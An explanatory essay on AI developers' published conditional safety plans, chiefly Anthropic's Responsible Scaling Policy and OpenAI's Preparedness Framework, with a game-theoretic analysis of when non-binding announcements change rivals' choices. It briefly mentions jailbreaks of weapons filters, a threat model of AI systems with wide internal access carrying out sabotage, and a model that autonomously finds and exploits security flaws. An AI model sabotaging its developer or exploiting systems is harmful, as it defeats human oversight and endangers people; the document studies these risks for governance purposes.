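# Publishing conditional plans as a way to coordinate AI development without binding commitments

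## What is a published plan, and when does it constrain?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish conditional plans, which state what they intend to do if a given condition is met, such as their models turning out to be dangerous or competitors taking certain steps. That condition is the plan's trigger. Most conditional plans are part of a frontier safety framework, the published policy in which a developer explains how it tests for severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Each company wrote its own framework and can rewrite it, whereas a company cannot drop a binding commitment at will, because a law, a contract or an outside party enforces it.

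Publishing a plan could matter even if its author remains free to abandon it. Publication may make the author more likely to carry out the plan. Or it may not change what the author does, but lead rivals and regulators, who now know the plan, to make different choices.

Anthropic provided an example on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the start of pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it operates) and to improve its alignment (how closely its behaviour follows what its developers intend). According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期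 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports the condition that Anthropic will delay the start again if it judges in January that the improvements fall short.

Publication is very unlikely to have caused the first six weeks of waiting, because Anthropic had already decided not to start training when Amodei posted his essay on the last day of November. Knowing that the essay was coming may have firmed up that decision, but outsiders can't tell. Publication may have more effect in January. Anthropic has said publicly that it will wait if it is dissatisfied, so it may find it harder to start training with safeguards that its own staff consider weak. Still, Anthropic decides whether it is satisfied, and no outsider can make it wait.

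News reports also described different actions. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These may both be true, but a competitor setting its own schedule would need to know which action it was responding to.

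### Forecasts, goals, promises and duties

Statements about future conduct differ in what follows if the author acts differently. A forecast of one's own conduct is then merely wrong. In October 2024 Anthropic published what it called "non-binding descriptions" of the safeguards it planned for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which are graded sets of security and deployment controls. Its policy required it to meet the ASL-3 standard once its models had certain capabilities, but the descriptions were only a forecast of how it would do so.

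With a public goal, the author names a target and invites people to check whether it is met. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic described its confidence as moderate. It finished on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. If it had failed, it would only have had to report the miss. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes such goals as "not hard commitments".

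A revocable promise goes further, since an author who departs from it has either broken or withdrawn it. In an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the remaining unilateral commitments include keeping at least ASL-3 protections at Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons thresholds. Withdrawing a promise requires a policy change, which the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose and the board approves after consulting a separate body of trustees. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes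 effect.

A company has an enforceable duty when someone else can hold the company to it. Anthropic handles the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, in compliance documents separate from its RSP. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that the company writes one submission for the law and another "for real". Nathan Calvin, whose list of objections Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called the legal document weaker than the RSP and said that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If they are right, the separation shows a drawback of enforcement, since a company has a reason to put less in a document that it expects a state to enforce. Outsiders might then learn more about what the company really intends from a plan that binds no one.

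The same act can have any of these standings. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable. Amodei also wants legislators to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Companies could not end the legally required wait at will, as Anthropic can with its trial.

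### Constraint and signalling value

The effect of publishing a plan is the difference between what happens when a developer publishes it and what would have happened if the developer had made the same plan, on the same day and for the same reasons, but kept it private. Constraint is the resulting change in the developer's own actions. Signalling value is the change in what others believe, and therefore do, while the developer's own actions stay the same.

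Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic reaches January unhappy with its safeguards. It would have waited two more weeks if it had kept its plan private, but because it published the plan, it waits five. The constraint is the three-week difference. Now suppose Anthropic would have waited five weeks either way, but a competitor reads the plan and decides it can take two extra weeks for testing. In that case the constraint is zero, and the competitor's two extra weeks are signalling value.

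| | Others act differently | Others act as they would have anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **The publisher acts differently** | Both effects: the developer keeps to a delay it would have cut short, and a rival that trusts the plan tests for longer | Constraint only: the developer keeps to the delay to avoid embarrassment, and rivals carry on |
| **The publisher acts as it would have anyway** | Signalling only: the developer would have waited in any case, and a rival that feared losing ground by waiting now waits too | Neither: the developer would have waited in any case, and nobody believes the plan or has a use for it |

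Only the bottom-left cell is contested. A plan there does not restrict its author, but it informs someone else, who acts on it. Economists call such a plan cheap talk if publishing it also costs nothing.

Both quantities compare what happened with what would have happened without publication, so a record of kept promises proves less than it seems to. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that did what it announced because it had announced it from one that would have done it anyway. The top-left cell also carries a risk of counting the same effect twice. If publication stretches the developer's wait from two weeks to five, and a rival slows down because it can see the longer wait, the rival is reacting to changed conduct. Its slowdown is a by-product of constraint and shouldn't also be counted as signalling value.

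### How a revocable text can change its author's conduct

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, gives the fullest inside account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the original scheme needed companies to find it embarrassing to miss a standard they had publicly associated with safety, but never needed ironclad commitments.

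He believes Anthropic would not have reached its level of jailbreak resistance without the RSP. The work involved teams with different managers and priorities, who had to build filters into live products, handle customers' complaints about false alarms and agree on exemptions. Everyone knew the goal was public and had the leadership's backing, so anyone who endangered it ran into friction. He saw a milder version of this effect after the company published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, when people who proposed a change would point out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

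Karnofsky worked on the policy and is describing what would have happened otherwise, so his account deserves somewhat less weight. But he also says he is unsure whether the jailbreak work was worth the effort, a doubt he would have left out if he were only trying to promote the policy.

He is more critical of the old policy's higher levels. He believed that meeting them on the schedule Anthropic's leadership thought plausible would have required the company to stop development, perhaps for years, or do something nearly as drastic. That prospect put pressure on the people assessing risk to conclude that models had not crossed the relevant thresholds, and it did little to spur the work. Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure. When the author of a plan also judges whether its trigger has occurred, publishing the plan can bias that judgement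 without changing the author's conduct. The January condition on Anthropic's training run raises the same concern, though a few more weeks' delay is far less drastic than a pause of years.

His rule of thumb is that a published target pushes a company hardest when the target is ambitious but achievable. Revision was slow. He began pressing for the new policy in February 2025, and Anthropic adopted it a year later.

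### Who reads the plan

Rivals are the obvious readers of a published plan. A competitor that learns of a delay can match it, use the time for its own safety work, or try to get ahead. Its preference depends on the kind of race it is in. In a coordination problem, each party wants to hold back if it expects the others to, and a believable plan can create that expectation. In a social dilemma, each party gains by racing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all held back, so a rival may believe the plan and still race.

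Karnofsky does not think the race to powerful AI is a coordination problem, and he thinks the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook social dilemma, is also a poor fit. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see another company's slowdown as an opportunity. If those companies would also reject an offer for everyone to stop, neither definition covers them. This is one insider's view, and he acknowledges that it could change.

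Regulators can copy a practice into law or ask a company why it has not done what it announced. Karnofsky's impression from policy discussions is that requiring what developers already do is much easier than requiring what none of them does. A plan the developer has begun to carry out is therefore more useful as a basis for legal requirements than a statement of intent alone.

Current staff and job candidates fall into different categories in the table. When a company's engineers work on safeguards because the company has announced a goal, their work is part of the company's own conduct, so it counts as constraint. Job candidates are outsiders, so their choices count as signalling. Amodei (2026) relies on them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost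 always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but sees a flaw in it: people who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to cite whatever Anthropic likes to hear, so other employers may overrate how much it matters to recruits.

Investors can change what they will pay for the company's shares or press its managers to change course. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose 8% to $99 after the November announcement. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, since the essay also contained other news. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day, and Mynavi News links the fall to Amodei's remark that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

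Finally, the public can compare what a company does with what it announced, and customers and voters can act on the comparison, but only if the plan was specific enough to check. A condition such as "if we are not satisfied in January" is hard for an outsider to check.

### Where the idea came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out the template for such plans in September 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a developer names the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe and the protections that scaling would then require, tests for warning signs, and prepares to pause if the capabilities arrive before the protections do. Outsiders must also be able to check that the developer follows through. From the start, METR wanted these policies to make further scaling conditional on successful safety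 work, and wanted adopting one to be a "strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would react to danger. It did not intend them to replace regulation.

METR also foresaw that cautious companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested a clause, now called an escape clause, that lets a developer relax its plan if rivals do not follow similar rules. A developer that used it was to say openly that its scaling was no longer safe.

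In 2024 Karnofsky generalised the scheme in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, calling it "if-then commitments", a term he credits to an earlier paper. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if it needs time to provide them. In his main example, X is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is deploying the model so that a determined user could not extract that help and storing the weights securely enough to keep terrorists from stealing them. People who disagree about whether X is near can still agree on the rule. Karnofsky left open whether companies would enforce it by choice or a regulator would, and he warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. At the time three developers had published detailed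 frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by a summit in France in 2025.

Those proposals concern what a developer should promise. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on the site AI Lab Watch, argued there for publishing what a developer already means to do. He thinks a company that identifies a good action should both take it and announce it, because the announcement draws attention, earns the company credit, makes it more likely to follow through and helps bring other companies along. Following through more reliably is a form of constraint, while bringing others along is mostly signalling. He also thinks companies should sometimes explain what they plan to do in various situations, and keep these explanations distinct from binding commitments. If a step would be burdensome and useless for one company to take alone, he wants the company to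 promise to act once it has assurance that the others will, and to explain what assurance it would accept.

Anthropic's current policy contains a few promises of that sort, including one to delay if its competitors can show strong safeguards that it cannot yet match. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, calls them an attempt "to signal intentions" and says that solving a coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He rates both their benefits and their downsides as low, because a company can rarely see how well its competitors protect their models. But he expects that such promises would do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom if every relevant company approached the matter as Anthropic does.

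## What have AI developers said they will do, and under what conditions?

Anthropic makes its promises about its competitors on one page in Appendix A, at the end of its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026). The appendix takes its main safety standard from Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which are in the body of the policy.

### Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry

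The policy covers four kinds of danger. Models might help people with no more than an undergraduate science degree make known types of chemical and biological weapons. They might replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new types. AI systems with wide access inside a company or government might carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. AI might also speed up research enough to upset the global balance of power, in fields such as weapons, robotics or AI itself. For each danger, Anthropic lists its own plans next to its recommendations for the industry.

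Anthropic's plans for known weapons nearly match its recommendations for developers. It expects its ASL-3 protections to satisfy its own recommendation, but doesn't guarantee it. The gap is wider for new types of weapon, where Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a larger set of uses, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. It recommends that developers go further and show that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. That would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by the think tank RAND. For automated research, Anthropic also recommends protection against a developer's own staff, including the chief executive.

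Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow these recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company writes that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Most of the recommendations call for a "strong argument" that a given harm is unlikely. Anthropic used to list the controls that future models would need, but found the lists too rigid. It concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and would like independent bodies to decide. Until they do, Anthropic has to judge both its own arguments and its competitors', and Appendix A depends on those judgements.

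### When a model counts as "highly capable"

Two of the three promises in Appendix A apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning it concludes that they have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models cross this threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably have to do with automation.

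Anthropic's test for acceleration requires that it observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

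Anthropic now says it has met this threshold, but it is unclear whether the promises in Appendix A now apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had determined the threshold was met because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. These statements can both be true, but the promises in Appendix A concern a highly capable model that a company has built or will soon build, and Anthropic did not identify the future models or give dates for them in the filing. It said it was still evaluating the implications.

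Outsiders would struggle to determine this themselves. METR reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's August risk report with access to the unredacted text. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of double, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. People who can read only the public version have much less information, since Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing its forecasts for future models.

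### The three promises in Appendix A

The promise headed "Anthropic in the lead" applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines it recommends for the industry. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

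This is the most demanding of the three promises, because Anthropic must meet a standard of safety that does not depend on how careful anyone else is. It is also the easiest to wait out. If Anthropic is three months ahead and delays while its competitors keep working, the lead will disappear and the promise will lapse within three months, whether or not the safety argument is ready. Anthropic needs clear evidence to enter the scenario but only a change in its beliefs to leave it. The promise may also seldom apply. According to Mathur, Amodei said in November that only a few months often separate the leading US companies, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Anthropic does not define "soon", but if a few months counts, it would need an unusually large lead for the promise to apply.

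Under the heading "Competitors have strong safety measures", Anthropic describes the opposite situation, in which others have highly capable models or soon will. If it has strong evidence that all of these competitors can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk for its own highly capable models. It will delay development and deployment until it judges, after its best efforts to assess the others, that it has done so. The delay would presumably also end if a careless competitor came close to building such a model, because the condition would no longer hold for all competitors.

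The requirement that all competitors have strong safety measures leaves a large gap. If two competitors are about to build highly capable models, one with excellent safeguards and one with poor ones, and Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, it has not promised to delay. This follows from the company's reasoning about collective action, since waiting would let the careless competitor determine how fast development proceeds. But an industry with both careful and careless companies seems at least as likely as one in which every company is careful.

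The last promise, "General upleveling", is the easiest to trigger and requires the least of Anthropic. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that even one competitor has a much better protection against a risk Anthropic prioritises, and Anthropic could adopt something as good for the same effort or less. For example, a competitor might publish a filter that stops far more jailbreaks at the same running cost. Anthropic would then make a "significant effort" to match or beat it, but would not necessarily delay anything. The promise includes no deadline and no mention of what happens if the effort fails. It could apply to today's products because it does not depend on anyone having a highly capable model.

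Anthropic calls these promises "necessarily high-level and limited". It expects to often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgement. The promises also don't list every situation in which it might wait. In April 2026, after readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The delay to its next training run is an example. Mathur reports that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training, and neither that change nor the review planned for January depends on what a competitor does.

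Amodei's November essay includes a much larger conditional plan, in brackets. He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In the same passage, he calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't say what evidence would change Anthropic's view or how the company would decide that its view had changed. A rival could learn from his statement how he wants people to see Anthropic, but could hardly plan around it.

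### Public goals with dates

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals with target dates, and most don't depend on a triggering event. Anthropic can miss these goals without breaking its policy. It may also change them, though it says it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. It must publish whether it meets each goal and discuss any failures in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months.

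The goals are easier to check than anything in Appendix A. Anthropic said in advance that it would measure success on its jailbreak goal, which it completed in October, with a report comparing its own findings with those of its bug bounty. It then ran the comparison on bounties held between 20 April and 11 September. However, Anthropic wrote the report and assessed the result itself. Goals can also change after the company reaches them. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched a set of ambitious security research projects, so it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects.

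A goal of this kind gives competitors a fairly good idea of what Anthropic's staff will work on over the next year. It doesn't indicate how Anthropic would respond to a competitor's choices, which a company would want to know when considering whether to slow down.

### When rivals' carelessness can justify more risk

The promises in Appendix A can only add to Anthropic's safeguards. But elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic allows itself to go ahead at a high level of risk on the grounds that others are already creating that risk. It calls this marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that its models add relatively little to the danger that other AI systems pose anyway.

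If Anthropic relies on this marginal risk argument while industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its models and protections with those of its competitors in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of proceeding and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's trustees must approve it too.

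When OpenAI introduced the current version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before adjusting them, it would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

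The clause says only that OpenAI "may" relax its safeguards, so a rival cannot infer that it would. OpenAI did not need the clause to give itself this permission, because it can rewrite the framework whenever it likes. The clause does add steps that OpenAI has said it would take first. The most useful of these for outsiders is the public acknowledgement, without which a regulator might learn of weaker safeguards only after something had gone wrong.

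OpenAI's trigger is also easier to observe than most of Anthropic's. Anyone can see that a company has released a model, and independent testers can often check what it does and how well its filters work. It is harder to tell whether a competitor will "soon develop" a model, because that depends on work inside the company. OpenAI would still make the difficult judgements itself, such as whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and whether relaxing its own would add to the danger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders can approve or reject internal recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

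OpenAI may change the clause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the highest in the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this called for stronger safeguards, and it still linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the company's protections for each stage of a model's life, from sandboxed research to public release.

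Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is designed to meet the baseline requirements of California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

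### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the most drastic plan. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of the race to AGI would leave no time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

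If rivals believed this promise, a careful project in the lead would no longer need to hurry for fear of OpenAI. But OpenAI decides who is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and reasonable people can disagree widely about the odds of AGI within two years. If OpenAI did not want to stop, it could deny in good faith that either condition had been met. The promise also gives OpenAI no reason to help a careless leader, so it may most influence a rival that wants to show it is careful.

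### Google DeepMind, Meta and others

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection. In the February 2025 edition, Google DeepMind wrote that some protections do much less good for society unless every relevant developer adopts them. It presented these as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic made much the same argument a year later when it separated its plans from its recommendations. Google DeepMind's version is harder to use as a guide to its conduct because it does not state how many other organisations would have to take part or which protocols it would drop, and it has no equivalent of OpenAI's promise to acknowledge a change in public.

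Meta said in its 2025 Frontier AI Framework that it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios if it could not reduce the risk. If a rival has already released a model that enables the same scenario, Meta's model may no longer be unique, and the commitment may not apply. Another company's careless release could therefore loosen Meta's restrictions without Meta deciding to change them.

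Other developers' plans depend mainly on tests of their own models. Elon Musk's company xAI took this approach in its 2025 risk management framework, as did Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, in a framework it wrote that year with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The Shanghai framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones and calls for suspending development or deployment in the red zone. These plans are conditional, but they give a rival little reason to expect that these developers would match its restraint.

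The table covers the plans in which a rival's conduct affects the outcome.

| Who | Trigger | Action | Could an outsider check the trigger? | Does the clause raise or lower safeguards in response to rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, "Anthropic in the lead" | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Hardly, because it depends on unreleased models at several companies | Raises them while rivals are well behind; the extra requirement lapses when they catch up |
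| **Anthropic**, "Competitors have strong safety measures" | Strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, now or soon, can argue strongly that risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does | Only in part, and only if every competitor publishes detailed evidence | Raises |
| **Anthropic**, "General upleveling" | Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Often, if the competitor publishes its method and results; the cost to Anthropic is private | Raises |
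| **Anthropic**, marginal risk analysis | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk others already pose | Publish a comparison with competitors; obtain approval from the board and trustees if the argument plays a major role | Partly, through the published Risk Report | Allows it to proceed at higher risk |
| **OpenAI**, Preparedness Framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax its requirements, after meeting four conditions | Largely: the release is public, but whether safeguards are comparable is a judgement | May lower, but to a level still above the rival's |
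| **OpenAI**, Charter (2018) | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first | Stop competing and start assisting | No, since it rests on a forecast and on OpenAI's view of the project | Neither directly; it removes a competitor |
| **Google DeepMind**, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Other relevant developers do not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt some of its own protocols | Partly, from published frameworks; the number of developers required is unstated | May lower |
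| **Meta**, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Its model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and it cannot reduce the risk | Stop development | Partly: outsiders can test released rival models, but not Meta's unreleased one | May lower, if a rival's release means Meta's model is no longer unique |

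## When can an announcement that binds no one change a rival's choice?

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to train a model more dangerous than any before it. Each must decide whether to hold back until its safeguards are ready or race ahead, without seeing the other's decision. B has published a plan to hold back but is free to ignore it. Whether the plan matters to A depends on what A stands to gain or lose. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

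| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both hold back, because neither falls behind and nobody builds an unsafe model. A developer that holds back alone does worst, because it loses its customers and its rival builds the dangerous model anyway. A developer that races alone gains a commercial lead but also faces the danger, so it does slightly worse than if both had held back. Game theorists call this kind of coordination problem a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for rabbits separately.

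Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back. If A holds back, it can expect 5*p*. If A races, it can expect 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Holding back is better when 5*p* > 2 + 2*p*, or *p* > 2/3. If A thinks B is as likely to race as to hold back, A will race, even though it would much prefer that neither of them raced.

### How far a plan should move A's beliefs

Now suppose B has already decided either to hold back ("cautious") or to race ("racing"). Nothing B publishes will change that decision, so the plan does not constrain B and can only have an effect by influencing A. At first, A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is cautious. A expects a payoff of 1.5 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it plans to race.

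B then publishes a loosely worded safety plan, the kind that 90% of cautious developers and 60% of racing developers would publish. Out of 100 developers like B, 30 are cautious and 27 of them publish the plan. The other 70 are racing, and 42 of them publish it. Only 27 of the 69 publishers are cautious, so A should raise its estimate that B is cautious from 30% to 39%. A still races, because 39% is well short of two-thirds.

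Suppose instead that B publishes a more revealing plan, which 80% of cautious developers but only 10% of racing developers would publish. The publishers now comprise 24 cautious developers and 7 racing ones, so A's estimate that B is cautious rises to 77%. A expects about 3.9 from holding back and 3.5 from racing, so it holds back. B behaves the same way whichever plan it publishes, so A changes course only because of what the plan signals about B.

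The second plan is far more informative, even though fewer cautious developers publish it, because what A learns from a plan depends on how much more often cautious developers publish it than racing ones do. A starts with odds of 3 to 7 that B is cautious and needs odds better than 2 to 1, so the plan has to be more than 4.7 times as common among cautious developers as among racing ones. Merely publishing a frontier safety framework probably doesn't meet that threshold, since developers with very different attitudes to risk have done so. A rival would have to learn what it can from the framework's details.

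A is still taking a risk, because 7 of the 31 developers that publish the second plan will race and leave A with nothing. If B could have published the second plan but publishes nothing, A's estimate of the chance that B is cautious falls from 30% to 9%.

### Why a racing developer might publish the same plan

The second plan worked only because few racing developers published it, and it isn't obvious why more wouldn't. A racing B gets 4 instead of 2 if it persuades A to hold back, so if publishing has no downside, every racing developer has a reason to do it. Once all developers of both kinds publish the plan, A learns nothing from it and is back at 30%.

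*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) separates two properties that bear on whether a listener should believe a statement of intent. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to follow through. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

B's message that it will hold back is self-committing. If B thinks A believes it and will hold back, B gets 5 by holding back too and only 4 by racing. But the message isn't self-signalling, because B benefits from A's restraint even if B intends to race.

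In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that this second failure is fatal. In his example, two players get 9 each if they both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. A player who cooperates alone gets 0, while the other gets 8. Whatever a player intends to do, they do better if the other cooperates, so both will promise to cooperate. Aumann concludes that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

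Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but suspect that talk would still do a lot to help the players coordinate. An earlier remark by Farrell, which Charness also quotes, helps explain the disagreement. Aumann's objection is compelling if a player chooses a move before sending a message, because a player who has already decided to defect loses nothing by lying. The objection is less clear if the message comes first, because a player who has promised to cooperate, and expects the other to believe it, does best by cooperating. Charness's experiments broadly supported this distinction, and messages sent before the decision worked well in a game with the same two-thirds threshold as A's.

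AI developers often make at least part of the decision before they publish a plan. A company that has already bought the chips for a training run and promised investors a release date may have little choice left by then. When Anthropic made its November announcement, the first delay was already settled, but the January decision was still open.

The payoff from racing alone determines which of these properties B's message has. The table below changes only that number.

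| Payoff from racing alone | A holds back if its estimate is above | If B expects A to believe it, B prefers to | Does a B that will race want A to believe it will hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/3 | Hold back (5 rather than 1) | No: it gets 1 if A holds back and 2 if A races |
| **4** | 2/3 | Hold back (5 rather than 4) | Yes: it gets 4 if A holds back and 2 if A races |
| **6** | No estimate is high enough | Race (6 rather than 5) | Yes: it gets 6 if A holds back and 2 if A races |

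If racing alone is worth 1, perhaps because the public and regulators would turn on the only company to race, the message is credible. B would have no reason to announce restraint while planning to race, since it would be worse off if A believed the announcement. A also needs less reassurance, so even the loosely worded plan, which raised A's estimate to 39%, would be enough to make it hold back.

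If the payoff for racing alone is 6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When B holds back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 4*p*, from racing and 5*p* from holding back. Racing is better for every *p*. Even if A were certain that B would hold back, it would still race, because 6 is more than 5. Better evidence about B's intentions therefore wouldn't change A's choice, and anyone who wanted to change it would have to change A's payoffs.

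With these numbers, if racing alone pays *x*, A needs *p* to be above 2/(7 − *x*). This threshold reaches 1 when *x* is 5. Messages are self-committing when *x* is below 5, but self-signalling only when *x* is below 2. When *x* is between 2 and 5, a plan could help both developers, but a developer that intends to race would also want to publish it.

### What could make a plan harder to fake

A plan is harder for racing developers to copy if it includes test results that take months to produce, or reveals weaknesses that a careless company would rather hide, though publishing such a plan is no longer cheap talk in the strict sense. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that explicit statements of commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own. They become informative only if the developers that make them reliably behave differently from those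 that don't. She suggests asking how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate.

A message can also be risky to send because of how the listener might react. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), the political scientist Robert Trager models crises in which a threatened state can find new allies, build arms or strike first, as well as decide whether to back down. He finds that adversaries' cheap talk can then change beliefs about their intentions. A hostile statement may provoke a damaging response, so a government has a reason not to make one lightly. Similarly, a developer that announces it will race risks prompting its rivals to speed up or regulators to intervene. Its rivals should therefore find that announcement easier to believe than a promise of restraint.

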